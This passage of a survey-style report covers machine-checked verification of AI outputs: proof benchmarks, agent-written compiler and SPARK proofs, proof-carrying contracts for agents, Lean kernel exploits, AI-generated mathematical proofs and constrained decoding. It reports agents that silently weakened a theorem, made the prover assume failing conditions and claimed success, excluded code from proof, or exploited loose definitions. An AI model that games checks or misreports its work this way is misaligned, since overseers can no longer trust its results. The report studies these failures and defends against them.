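| Benchmark | What the model must do | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Prove given Lean programs | 3.2% | 99.5% |
| AlgoVeri | Write and prove Lean programs | 11.7% | 100% |
| Vericoding | Write and prove Lean programs | 17.9% of 2,361 tasks | 95.0% of 423 tasks |
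| VeriContest | Prove given Rust programs | 13.95% | 100% |
| DafnyBench | Restore missing proof hints in Dafny | 67.8% | 89.2% |

The gains come from more attempts and time as well as better models. Most of the earlier tests allowed between one and ten attempts, while recent agents can try out steps in the proof assistant and revise a proof for hours. But newer models also do much better under the same limits. Serbanuta and colleagues tested several models this way on the same ten theorems. Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved eight at its lowest effort setting and all ten at every higher setting.

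Larger programs remain difficult. Li and Wang tested eight agents. Seven were allowed 100 tool calls per program, and the eighth, which used the open-weight model Leanstral 1.5, was allowed 400. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, proved 89.2% of the smaller programs and 50.0% of the larger ones, or 73.0% overall. The next best, GPT-6 Sol, proved 18.9% overall. Loops still account for much of the work, as they did for Necula and Lee. The largest tenth of the theorems in Opus 5.5's proofs contained nearly half of the proof steps, and most of these theorems concerned loops, recursion or invariants.

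*Vero* (2026) tests agents on whole code repositories. The strongest agent passed over 80% of the individual specifications, but completed only 27 of 43 repositories when it had to write both code and proofs. It had trouble finding invariants shared by several parts of a repository and keeping the whole repository consistent.

A benchmark score also depends on the quality of the specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, and found that 80 of its 161 entries had arguably wrong reference specifications, all 80 of which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

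### Experience with larger projects

#### A compiler proof

CertiCoq compiles programs from Rocq's own language into C or WebAssembly. One of its steps rewrites a program so that every intermediate result has a name. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to prove that this step does not change what the program computes.

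Human experts had spent several months on the proof for a closely related step. The agent used their proof as a template and finished its own in about 96 hours, with Paraskevopoulou giving guidance in plain language and correcting two commands by hand. The attempt depended heavily on the template. When first asked to complete an abandoned partial proof, the agent had repeated itself without making progress.

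The agent also weakened a theorem without reporting it. Paraskevopoulou wanted to prove that a program that runs forever still does so after the rewriting. The human proof had done this by counting steps, but that method fails here because the rewriting can reduce the number of steps. The agent removed the bound on steps from the theorem and proved the weaker statement. Rocq accepted the proof because it was valid for that statement. The change was noticed only during work on the top-level theorem, and the finished proof covers only programs that terminate.

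#### The Aria harness

A *harness* is software that surrounds an agent, limits what it can do and determines when it has succeeded. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) built a harness called Aria that guards against altered statements. They tested it on Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. They deleted the proof of each lemma in Iris's four core modules, left the statement in place, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write a new proof.

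Aria rejected any attempt that dropped or changed a lemma, or that used `Admitted`, a command that makes Rocq accept a claim without proof. It also stopped any proof step that ran longer than five minutes. After each rejection, the agent received the error message and the goal it still had to prove, and could try again up to 30 times. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79.2% of them at the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time. It also proved all 217 lemmas in a set about Rust's standard libraries.

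The original Iris proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues cut off network access and report that the new proofs differ from the originals, except for trivial lemmas. The agent also proved 72 lemmas from parts of Iris that nobody had yet ported to Lean, though Rocq proofs of that material existed.

Another reason for caution is that experts had already divided the theory into thousands of lemmas, each provable from earlier ones. The agents in *Vero* had the most difficulty organising a large proof in this way.

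#### Security software with layered checks

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write the specifications too. The agents produced nearly all of a 78,000-line collection of security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for verification. The collection includes encryption routines and the protocols behind secure web connections and remote logins. A human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the specifications, but wrote no code or proofs for the agents.

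SPARK's prover proved all 49,280 conditions it generated from the code. For most modules, this shows only that the program never makes certain errors while running, such as reading outside an array. Only a few components, including the AES encryption routines, are proved to compute the right function. Philipp therefore also tested the code against published inputs and outputs, tried connecting it to independently written software, and measured whether its running times leak secrets.

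These weaker checks caught errors that the proofs missed. In the remote-login protocol SSH, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for encryption keys. Every proof passed and the opening exchange appeared to work, but the first encrypted message failed when the program communicated with OpenSSH, a standard implementation. In FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers, an encoding routine was correct only for the scheme's smallest setting, and published test data for the larger settings exposed the error. The prover was not required to check the order of the fields in SSH or the encoding for FrodoKEM's larger settings.

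The agents also sometimes evaded the prover. One used a command that made the prover assume failing conditions were true, then reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, agents began excluding code from the proof instead. A later section discusses this kind of behaviour.

Philipp estimates that the work needed 20 to 40 times less human time than verification by hand. The estimate is rough because it rests mainly on one comparison, between about six hours of supervision for FrodoKEM and six weeks of a junior developer's work on a similar implementation.

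### Proof length

Proofs are usually longer than the code they cover. Necula and Lee's were about three times as long. Claude Opus 5.5 added about 150 lines of Lean for the digit-reversal function, whose abridged listing has 11 lines. Models can also write longer proofs than people do. Paraskevopoulou's model-written proof has 7,783 lines, while the human proof used as its template has 5,294, although the new proof was also more complicated in some respects.

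In principle, a proof can grow exponentially with the length of a program if the program contains many branches in a row. Necula and Lee suggest placing invariants between sections of the program, so that the producer can prove each section separately.

A long proof adds little to the overseer's work, because the overseer doesn't read it and a machine can usually check it quickly. Most of the effort goes into finding the proof. In Ganguly and colleagues' single-agent runs, the model's work took 86% of the time and Lean's checks took 9%.

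### Proofs attached to actions

An agent that makes payments or books travel decides what to do next as results come in, so nobody can verify its whole plan in advance. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) adapts proof-carrying code to this situation by requiring a proof for each action. The parties first write a formal contract. When the agent proposes an action, a program called the Airlock works out what must be true for the action to comply with the contract, and the agent must supply a Lean proof of that statement. The Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is valid, and the agent has no other way to affect the outside world.

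In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three clauses that must hold at all times:

- Spending commitments, including fees, stay within €2,000.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The agency receives €300 once the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa is granted.

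Suppose the agent's first booking is a €900 hotel with a rating of 8. The agent must prove that 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000 and 8 ≥ 7, which is easy. To spend another €1,200, it would have to prove that 900 + 1,200 ≤ 2,000. This is false, so no proof exists and the Airlock blocks the payment. The Airlock also blocks the agent from booking a hotel with a rating of 5 that pays the agency a commission, or sending the passport to an address planted in a malicious email, without needing to detect the conflict of interest or the attack.

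The contract states what must remain true, so it doesn't have to list every permitted action. For example, the agent can divide the budget among the three nights in any way. Each proof must cover every result that the action could have according to a formal model of the tool, including any fees. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses then hold throughout the task for any agent, even a malicious one. The guarantee depends on the Airlock isolating the agent and on the tools behaving as modeled. If the booking tool could add a fee that its model left out, spending could exceed €2,000 even though every proof was valid.

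The proofs also don't show that the contract expresses what the family wants. The contract's rating clause relies on an AI model, chosen when the parties sign, that rates hotels from photos and reviews. A proof establishes that the recorded rating is at least 7, but not that the hotel is good. The formal clauses in the example also don't cover location or value for money. The agent could book three hotels far apart, or choose an expensive one that pays commission over a cheaper and better one, and still prove that every booking respects the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement cannot fix a contract with the wrong requirements. They suggest building contracts from reviewed templates and reusable modules for common tasks such as payments.

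Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, measured how much an incomplete policy can let through. In a test file system, Lean checked each proposed action against written conditions on the state before and after it. This blocked 67% of Koomullil's planted unsafe actions and no legitimate ones, while a list of forbidden command patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The remaining unsafe actions passed Lean's check because the conditions did not cover them. Koomullil knew which actions were unsafe and could therefore use the log to find the conditions that needed extending. In ordinary use, an unsafe action that the conditions miss looks the same in the log as one that the policy was meant to allow.

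## Mathematical results that come with a machine-checked proof

AI systems produced hundreds of new mathematical results in 2026, many with a formal proof in Lean. In September, Anthropic released a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers, more than 40% of them with Lean code. In November, a mathematician working with Claude published a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. This is more than anyone could read, and it is the largest trial so far of outputs designed to be checked mechanically. As with a program's specification, a person still has to judge whether each theorem's statement is the intended one.

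### How Lean checks a proof

Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, use a school inequality to illustrate what a reader of Lean code has to look at. With the variables renamed, its statement is:

```
theorem mean_ineq (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
  Real.sqrt (x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2
```

The first line introduces two real numbers and the assumptions that neither is negative. The second gives the conclusion, that the square root of their product is at most their average.

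After stating a theorem, people and models usually write its proof with *tactics*, commands that search for a piece of the argument, such as a chain of simple inequalities. The tactics produce a *proof term*, which spells out the argument in Lean's core language, where a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel checks that the term has the type given by the statement, much as a compiler checks that a function returns the right kind of data. Lean's documentation explains that a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks only the finished term.

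A proof can also depend on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem, including those used by the theorems it relies on. Three axioms are standard parts of Lean's logic. If the list contains `sorryAx`, the proof has a gap somewhere, because Lean treats the placeholder `sorry` as an axiom. Any other entry is an extra assumption that the reader must assess.

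There are strong grounds for trusting Lean's logic itself. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) builds on the known result that this logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" (a kind of very large infinite set) is consistent. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore imply one in a well-studied extension of set theory.

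The reader can skip the proof and its lemmas. Mickus and Petkevičius point out that even a bizarre lemma cannot make a faithful main statement false once the kernel has accepted the complete proof. But the reader must understand the statement and every definition it uses. If a model changed the assumptions above to 1 ≤ x and 1 ≤ y, the kernel would accept a proof, but the theorem would no longer cover x = 1/2.

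Definitions can mislead in less obvious ways. Lean's square-root function has to return a real number for every input, so it returns 0 for negative ones. If the assumption x + y ≥ 0 replaced the two original ones, the inequality would still be provable. For x = 10 and y = −1 it would become 0 ≤ 4.5, although their product, −10, has no real square root.

### Buzzard's four questions

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, set out four questions to ask about any Lean repository, especially an AI-generated one, in the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

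1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard saw no reason to expect OpenAI's proofs to fail these tests, but noted that for many of the papers nobody had yet run every test.

#### Matching the statement

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean definition that appears to express this. Its second line reads:

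```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The definition compiles, but it is wrong. Lean's ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would soon be found, because no proof of a false statement can compile. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the statement easier to prove. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a group of research agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition.

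Anyone who knows some Lean can check that a one-line statement about whole numbers means what it should, but this is harder for the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which fall into several infinite families plus 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The company Axiom Math has announced a Lean proof. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that affect what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

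Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition described the wrong group, a simple group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But the proof is no evidence against a definition that is too loose, because a list with extra groups would make the theorem weaker and still provable.

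How much an overseer must read to check a formal statement depends on how many of the definitions it uses are already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where human experts have checked them. The length of the proof matters little. For example, the Hodge conjecture has no proof in Lean, but a proposed formal statement of it needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

OpenAI's release shows a simpler mismatch. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "proved in Lean" would be wrong about one time in eight. *Studying proof data with proof theory*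 (2026) warns that this distinction is lost when a collection does not separate finished formalisations from incomplete ones.

Mickus and Petkevičius found a similar gap in a collaborative project on multiplying large integers quickly. The project's website marked 88% of the individual entries and five of the ten main goals as proved. Only three of those five proofs established the full claim, while the other two covered fixed numerical cases. In a separate session on an open goal, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none brought the goal closer to a proof.

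Models can help check whether Lean code captures a paper's results, but they are not yet reliable enough to do it alone. Mickus and Petkevičius cite tests of two models on this task. In 17.9% of the cases where Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that a result had been formalised, the Lean statement was weaker than the paper's. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the results that had been formalised.

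#### Compiling the code

Compiling a large repository can take more computing power than a reader has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard put the code in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete files. The compilation quickly ran out of memory, and Buzzard told Anthropic that no verdict was possible until the code compiled. Anthropic then lent Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

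#### Confirming what the code proves

Lean's editor shows blue check marks beside a proved theorem, even if the proof relies on another theorem whose own proof is unfinished. The list of axioms matters because it reveals such gaps. Lean also lets authors define new notation and run arbitrary programs while a file compiles. A hostile author could use these features to change what a statement means, or to add a theorem to Lean's records without a check. The Lean reference manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious.

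A replay tool guards against some of these tricks by passing the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches theorems that bypassed the kernel the first time. However, it does not check whether the stored statement is the intended one.

The manual therefore recommends a stricter tool, Comparator, for proofs that might be malicious. The user writes the statement, without a proof, in a trusted "challenge" file. Comparator compiles the submitted solution in a sandbox and exports its proof term. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the solution proves exactly the statement in the challenge file and uses only permitted axioms, then replays the proof. The proof service that Ganguly and colleagues built runs Comparator on every proof before returning it to the user. The manual lists the remaining assumptions, which include a secure sandbox, no bug shared by all the kernels used, and a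 correct challenge file.

#### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis says that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on one line. The number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof on November 20, 2026. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as Lean code and a four-page note, with no paper setting out the argument.

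A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof by answering Buzzard's questions in turn. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent comparison tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement. Several kernels written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

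Machines did almost all of the checking. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the five main theorems used only the three standard axioms. One independent kernel checked the full exported proof in under half an hour.

### Bugs in the kernel

Until the summer of 2026, people had found very few bugs that let Lean's kernel accept a false theorem. Then AI models became good at finding them. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean detected no gaps in the disproof, and its kernel accepted it.

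*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes a bug in how Lean's kernel checked certain data types. These types contain themselves inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a type by generating an auxiliary one. Parameters that the original type's fields never mentioned were missing from the auxiliary type, so the kernel did not check them. An ill-formed term in one of these parameters could lead the kernel to accept a proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. The developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

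Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because Lean's front end rejects the bad term. The exploit needed a program that sent the declaration straight to the kernel. De Moura still rejects banning such programs, because an attacker can also write compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad terms without help from the rest of Lean.

Comparator alone would not have stopped the exploit, because it replays proofs through the official kernel, which had the bug. Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust by Chris Bailey. Nanoda did check the part of the proof that the official kernel skipped, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developers had already fixed the one in nanoda.

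#### What independent kernels add

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), the creator of Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against relying on independent checkers. Paulson knew of no case of one catching an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and compares storing huge proof terms for a second program to check to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it does not start either. Paulson prefers a smaller kernel, as in the proof assistant HOL Light, where recursive data types and functions are derived from a few basic principles instead of being built in.

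Evidence on the other side arrived within two days. An OpenAI security model had found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reported that nanoda caught all of them. The record in August was more mixed, according to the release notes for Lean 4.33.1 (2026):

| Fault in the official kernel or the software it runs on | Outcome with nanoda |
|---|---|
| The result of comparing two terms could depend on earlier comparisons | Caught both exploits |
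| A test for whether a term is a proposition let some ill-formed terms through | Accepted the false proof |
| A counter could overflow and corrupt memory | Not affected |

An independent kernel blocks many attacks, but two kernels that follow the same design can share a mistake. A kernel with its own proof of correctness offers stronger protection. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote under Joachim Breitner's supervision. Its proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False if that set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

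This proof covers con-leche's algorithm, but the compiler and runtime that compile and run it could still have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to appear in Rust's as well. A single command now runs a proof through the official kernel and four others. De Moura warns that the current method will not scale to the libraries of a billion lines or more that some people propose.

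So far the threat has come from people looking for bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. A later section discusses how models behave when training rewards them for passing a proof checker.

#### A false proof that the axiom list exposes

The security firm Trail of Bits, with the help of GPT-5.6, found a separate bug that did not involve the kernel. Lean can speed up a long calculation by compiling it to machine code, running it, and recording the result as an axiom, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a function that extracts part of a string. If the requested part is one byte at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the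 entire original. This made it possible to prove in Lean that the same string was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

The editor showed its usual check marks, but `#print axioms` listed an extra axiom for the compiled calculation. A reader who checked the list would have noticed it, and Comparator would have rejected the proof if it had been set to allow only the standard axioms.

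### Verifying a theorem and verifying a text

Many AI-generated results consist of a paper in English and a Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof may give no reason to trust the paper's argument, because a model can change the argument when translating it into Lean.

They demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true because the polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a "proof" that used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT found the right factorisation and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

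Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up" in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean results need derivatives up to order m + 5, because they use a different infinite series. For another estimate, both the bound and the argument differ. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code does not show the paper to be right, not that the paper is wrong.

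Mathematical prose is often ambiguous, and they also argue on theoretical grounds that resolving its ambiguities is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. No algorithm can solve even the halting problem, so no translator can be guaranteed to be faithful to every text. A mathematician can still compare one short statement with its Lean version.

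The objection succeeds against the claim that Lean has verified the paper, but not against the claim that it has verified the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. If the final statement is faithful and its proof complete, an intermediate lemma can be weaker than the one in the paper, because the weaker lemma was evidently enough. The difference matters to someone who wants to use the paper's stronger lemma elsewhere or learn the method from the paper. To cover those uses, someone would have to formalise each lemma as written and ask Buzzard's first question about every one.

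### The dispute over unread proofs

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the classic case against proofs that nobody reads in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which they read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it, and use its ideas in other work. The three thought formal proofs about programs were too long and tedious to go through this process, so they could not earn the same kind of belief or add to anyone's understanding.

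The Lean proofs of 2026 strengthen this argument. In *Human skepticism and formal verification*, Friedman (2026) accepts Lean-verified results as true but considers this belief basically an appeal to authority. Friedman holds that mathematicians know a result is true only after they have studied it and convinced themselves.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, argue that because nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, a formal proof of it is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics. They expect Anthropic's 13 million lines to have little lasting value of this kind. They also describe a sphere-packing project in which the company Math, Inc. produced a formal proof before the original team finished its own. The team found that cleaning up the AI-generated code was more trouble than starting again.

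The best reply is that, although an unread proof explains nothing, knowing that a theorem is true is valuable even without understanding why. Navier–Stokes is a good example because its answer was in doubt, unlike that of Fermat's Last Theorem. Avigad and colleagues call the written proof mostly incomprehensible, yet say that the Lean proof leaves little doubt about the result. That assurance is often all an engineer or overseer needs when deciding whether to rely on a theorem. Mathematicians who want to understand the result can look for a simpler proof without wasting effort on a false claim.

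People can also miss errors when they read a proof. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI proof that was thought likely to be correct until criticism from experts and others led to a reassessment. Three papers in the October release have been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Lean's kernel rejects proofs that depend on such an error, though three cases are too few to compare error rates between papers with and without Lean code.

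Mathematicians still need the social process that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis described to check that a formal statement is the intended one. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that formal proofs make oversight manageable because checking a translated statement takes far less work than checking a proof. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) is less optimistic. It argues that when checking proofs takes no effort, the work shifts to judging whether statements are faithful and whether results matter, which only a limited number of people are qualified to do. How much work remains after a proof is finished can depend on whether experts have already vetted the statement. They had done so for the Riemann Hypothesis before the proof existed, and certification took a day. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is also finished, but someone still has to read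 the definitions.

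## Fixed formats, exact quotations and traceable figures

No formal proof can show that a model has read an invoice correctly or summarised a medical guideline fairly, and the same is true of most of what people ask AI systems for. But a user can ask for a fixed format, exact quotations, or figures that point back to a database. A simple program can check each of these, though a pass often establishes less than a reader might assume.

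### What a schema can test

A schema is a formal description of the outputs that a program will accept. Suppose a model reads an invoice and returns this record in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields:

```
{
  "supplier": "Northgate Tools",
  "issued": "2026-03-02",
  "due": "2026-04-01",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "amount": 1840,
  "status": "open"
}
```

A schema can test the type of each value, so it rejects an amount of "about 1,800" because it is text, not a number. It can set a range, which rules out an amount of −1840. It can also list the permitted values, such as EUR, GBP and USD for currency, so that "euros" fails.

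A program can then apply rules that compare fields. If the due date were 1 February 2026, both dates would satisfy the schema, but payment would be due before the supplier had issued the invoice. Other rules require totals to balance, as the next section explains. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system in which a model that compares figures must quote each one and state its period. The code rejects the comparison unless all the periods match and each quotation contains the stated year and no other. This stops a model from comparing one company's 2023 sales with another's 2024 sales, a mistake that no test of a single field could catch.

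If the amount on the invoice is 1,840, a record with 1,480 still passes all of these tests, and models often get values wrong. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models could produce valid JSON, but the best accuracy for the values inside it was 83.0% for text sources, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio.

### How masking enforces a format

A developer can test a record after the model has written it, or use constrained decoding to prevent violations from the start. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding blocks, or "masks", each token that would break the format and scales up the others so that their probabilities again add up to 1. If c stands for the prompt and everything written so far, the new probability of an allowed token t is

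p′(t | c) = p(t | c) / Z(c),

where p is the model's original probability and Z(c) is the total original probability of all the allowed tokens. Blocked tokens get probability zero.

Suppose the schema allows only "open", "paid" and "not due" as an invoice's status. The model gives 60% to "open", 15% to "paid" and 25% to "overdue". Blocking "overdue" leaves a total probability of Z = 0.75, so "open" rises to 80% and "paid" to 20%.

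The mask looks only one token ahead, which can distort longer answers. Suppose the model instead gives 90% to "not" and 10% to "open", and after "not" it gives 90% to "approved" and 10% to "due". The possible answers then have these probabilities:

| Status | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| not approved (forbidden) | 81% | 0% |
| open | 10% | 10% |
| not due | 9% | 90% |

The mask allows "not" because "not due" is a permitted answer, and "due" is then the only permitted continuation. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods that aim to match the model's own probabilities among complete valid answers, which here would give "open" about 53%. Computing these probabilities exactly is infeasible for real formats, so the methods approximate them.

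Masking can also hide a problem from the overseer. In this example, 81% of the records would break the schema without masking, and someone could find out why. Masking makes every record pass, and an unapproved invoice usually appears as "not due". Allowing a value such as "other" would give the model a way to avoid this error. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) cites measurements in which strict schemas produced more valid outputs but also more outputs that were valid and wrong, and recommends tracking the two rates separately.

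### The format tax

The format tax is the accuracy a model loses when it must answer in a prescribed format. Tam and colleagues drew attention to it in 2024, when they found that models reasoned worse if they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter formats made their reasoning worse still. Much of the later research attributed the loss to masking and tried to improve the masking.

#### Asking for a format and enforcing it

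Lee and colleagues measured the two effects separately. They gave ten models questions in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic, and compared free text with four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. In some runs the prompt only asked for the format, and in others masking also enforced it. The table shows average accuracy in free text and the change in percentage points under each condition.

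| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format requested and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-weight* | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| *Closed* | | | |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
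| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the open-weight models, most of the loss in accuracy came from requesting a format. Their average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when masking enforced it. Masking did raise the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these the request alone produced it.

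The three newer closed models lost no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano did badly when masking enforced any format except JSON. With XML, its math accuracy fell by 59 points because it often wrote a placeholder, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", instead of the answer. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered only JSON.

Accuracy recovered when the model reasoned before formatting its answer. In one method, the model answered in free text and a second request converted the answer to the required format. Compared with writing in the format directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 combinations and worsened it in 11.

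Neither method fully preserved prose quality. When Qwen3-8B was required to write in LaTeX, a model judge's rating of its writing fell from 51.5% to 37.8%. Writing freely and then converting the text still lowered the rating by 6.1 points. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging did not eliminate the loss, so the markup alone does not explain the lower ratings.

#### Large schemas and hard tasks

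Asking for a larger record gives an overseer more to check, but it can also make a model's answers less accurate. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested four models on hard competition problems, in free text and in a long JSON format with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and a check of that step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost as accurate in free text, at 88.7%, but fell to 52.5% in JSON. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%.

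Haiku's loss is less alarming than it looks, because nearly half of its JSON answers hit the length limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, its score recovered to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and a higher one barely improved its score. Fan concludes that a model working near the limit of its ability has little capacity left to maintain a complicated format. Long instructions explain part of GPT-4o-mini's loss, since it scored 53.7% when the prompt asked for the same details in ordinary prose.

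Haiku scored 90.3% with a small schema that had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, so its score did not drop. This agrees with the results of Lee and colleagues, whose schemas were also small. But GPT-4o's score fell from 58.7% to 17.0% when the schema had a field only for the answer and none for reasoning.

Fan also found signs that answering in JSON lowers accuracy in a much stronger model. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% on 133 competition problems when it answered in free text and 91.0% when it answered in JSON, but the difference was not statistically significant.

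#### When masking cannot hurt

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that masking a final answer cannot make the right answer less likely if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and the format permits the right answer. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the formula above, masking divides each of these by some Z, which is never more than 1, so the product can only rise or stay the same. In the invoice example, "open" stays at 10% and "not due" rises from 9% to 90%. The proof does not apply if the right answer is "not approved", which the schema forbids.

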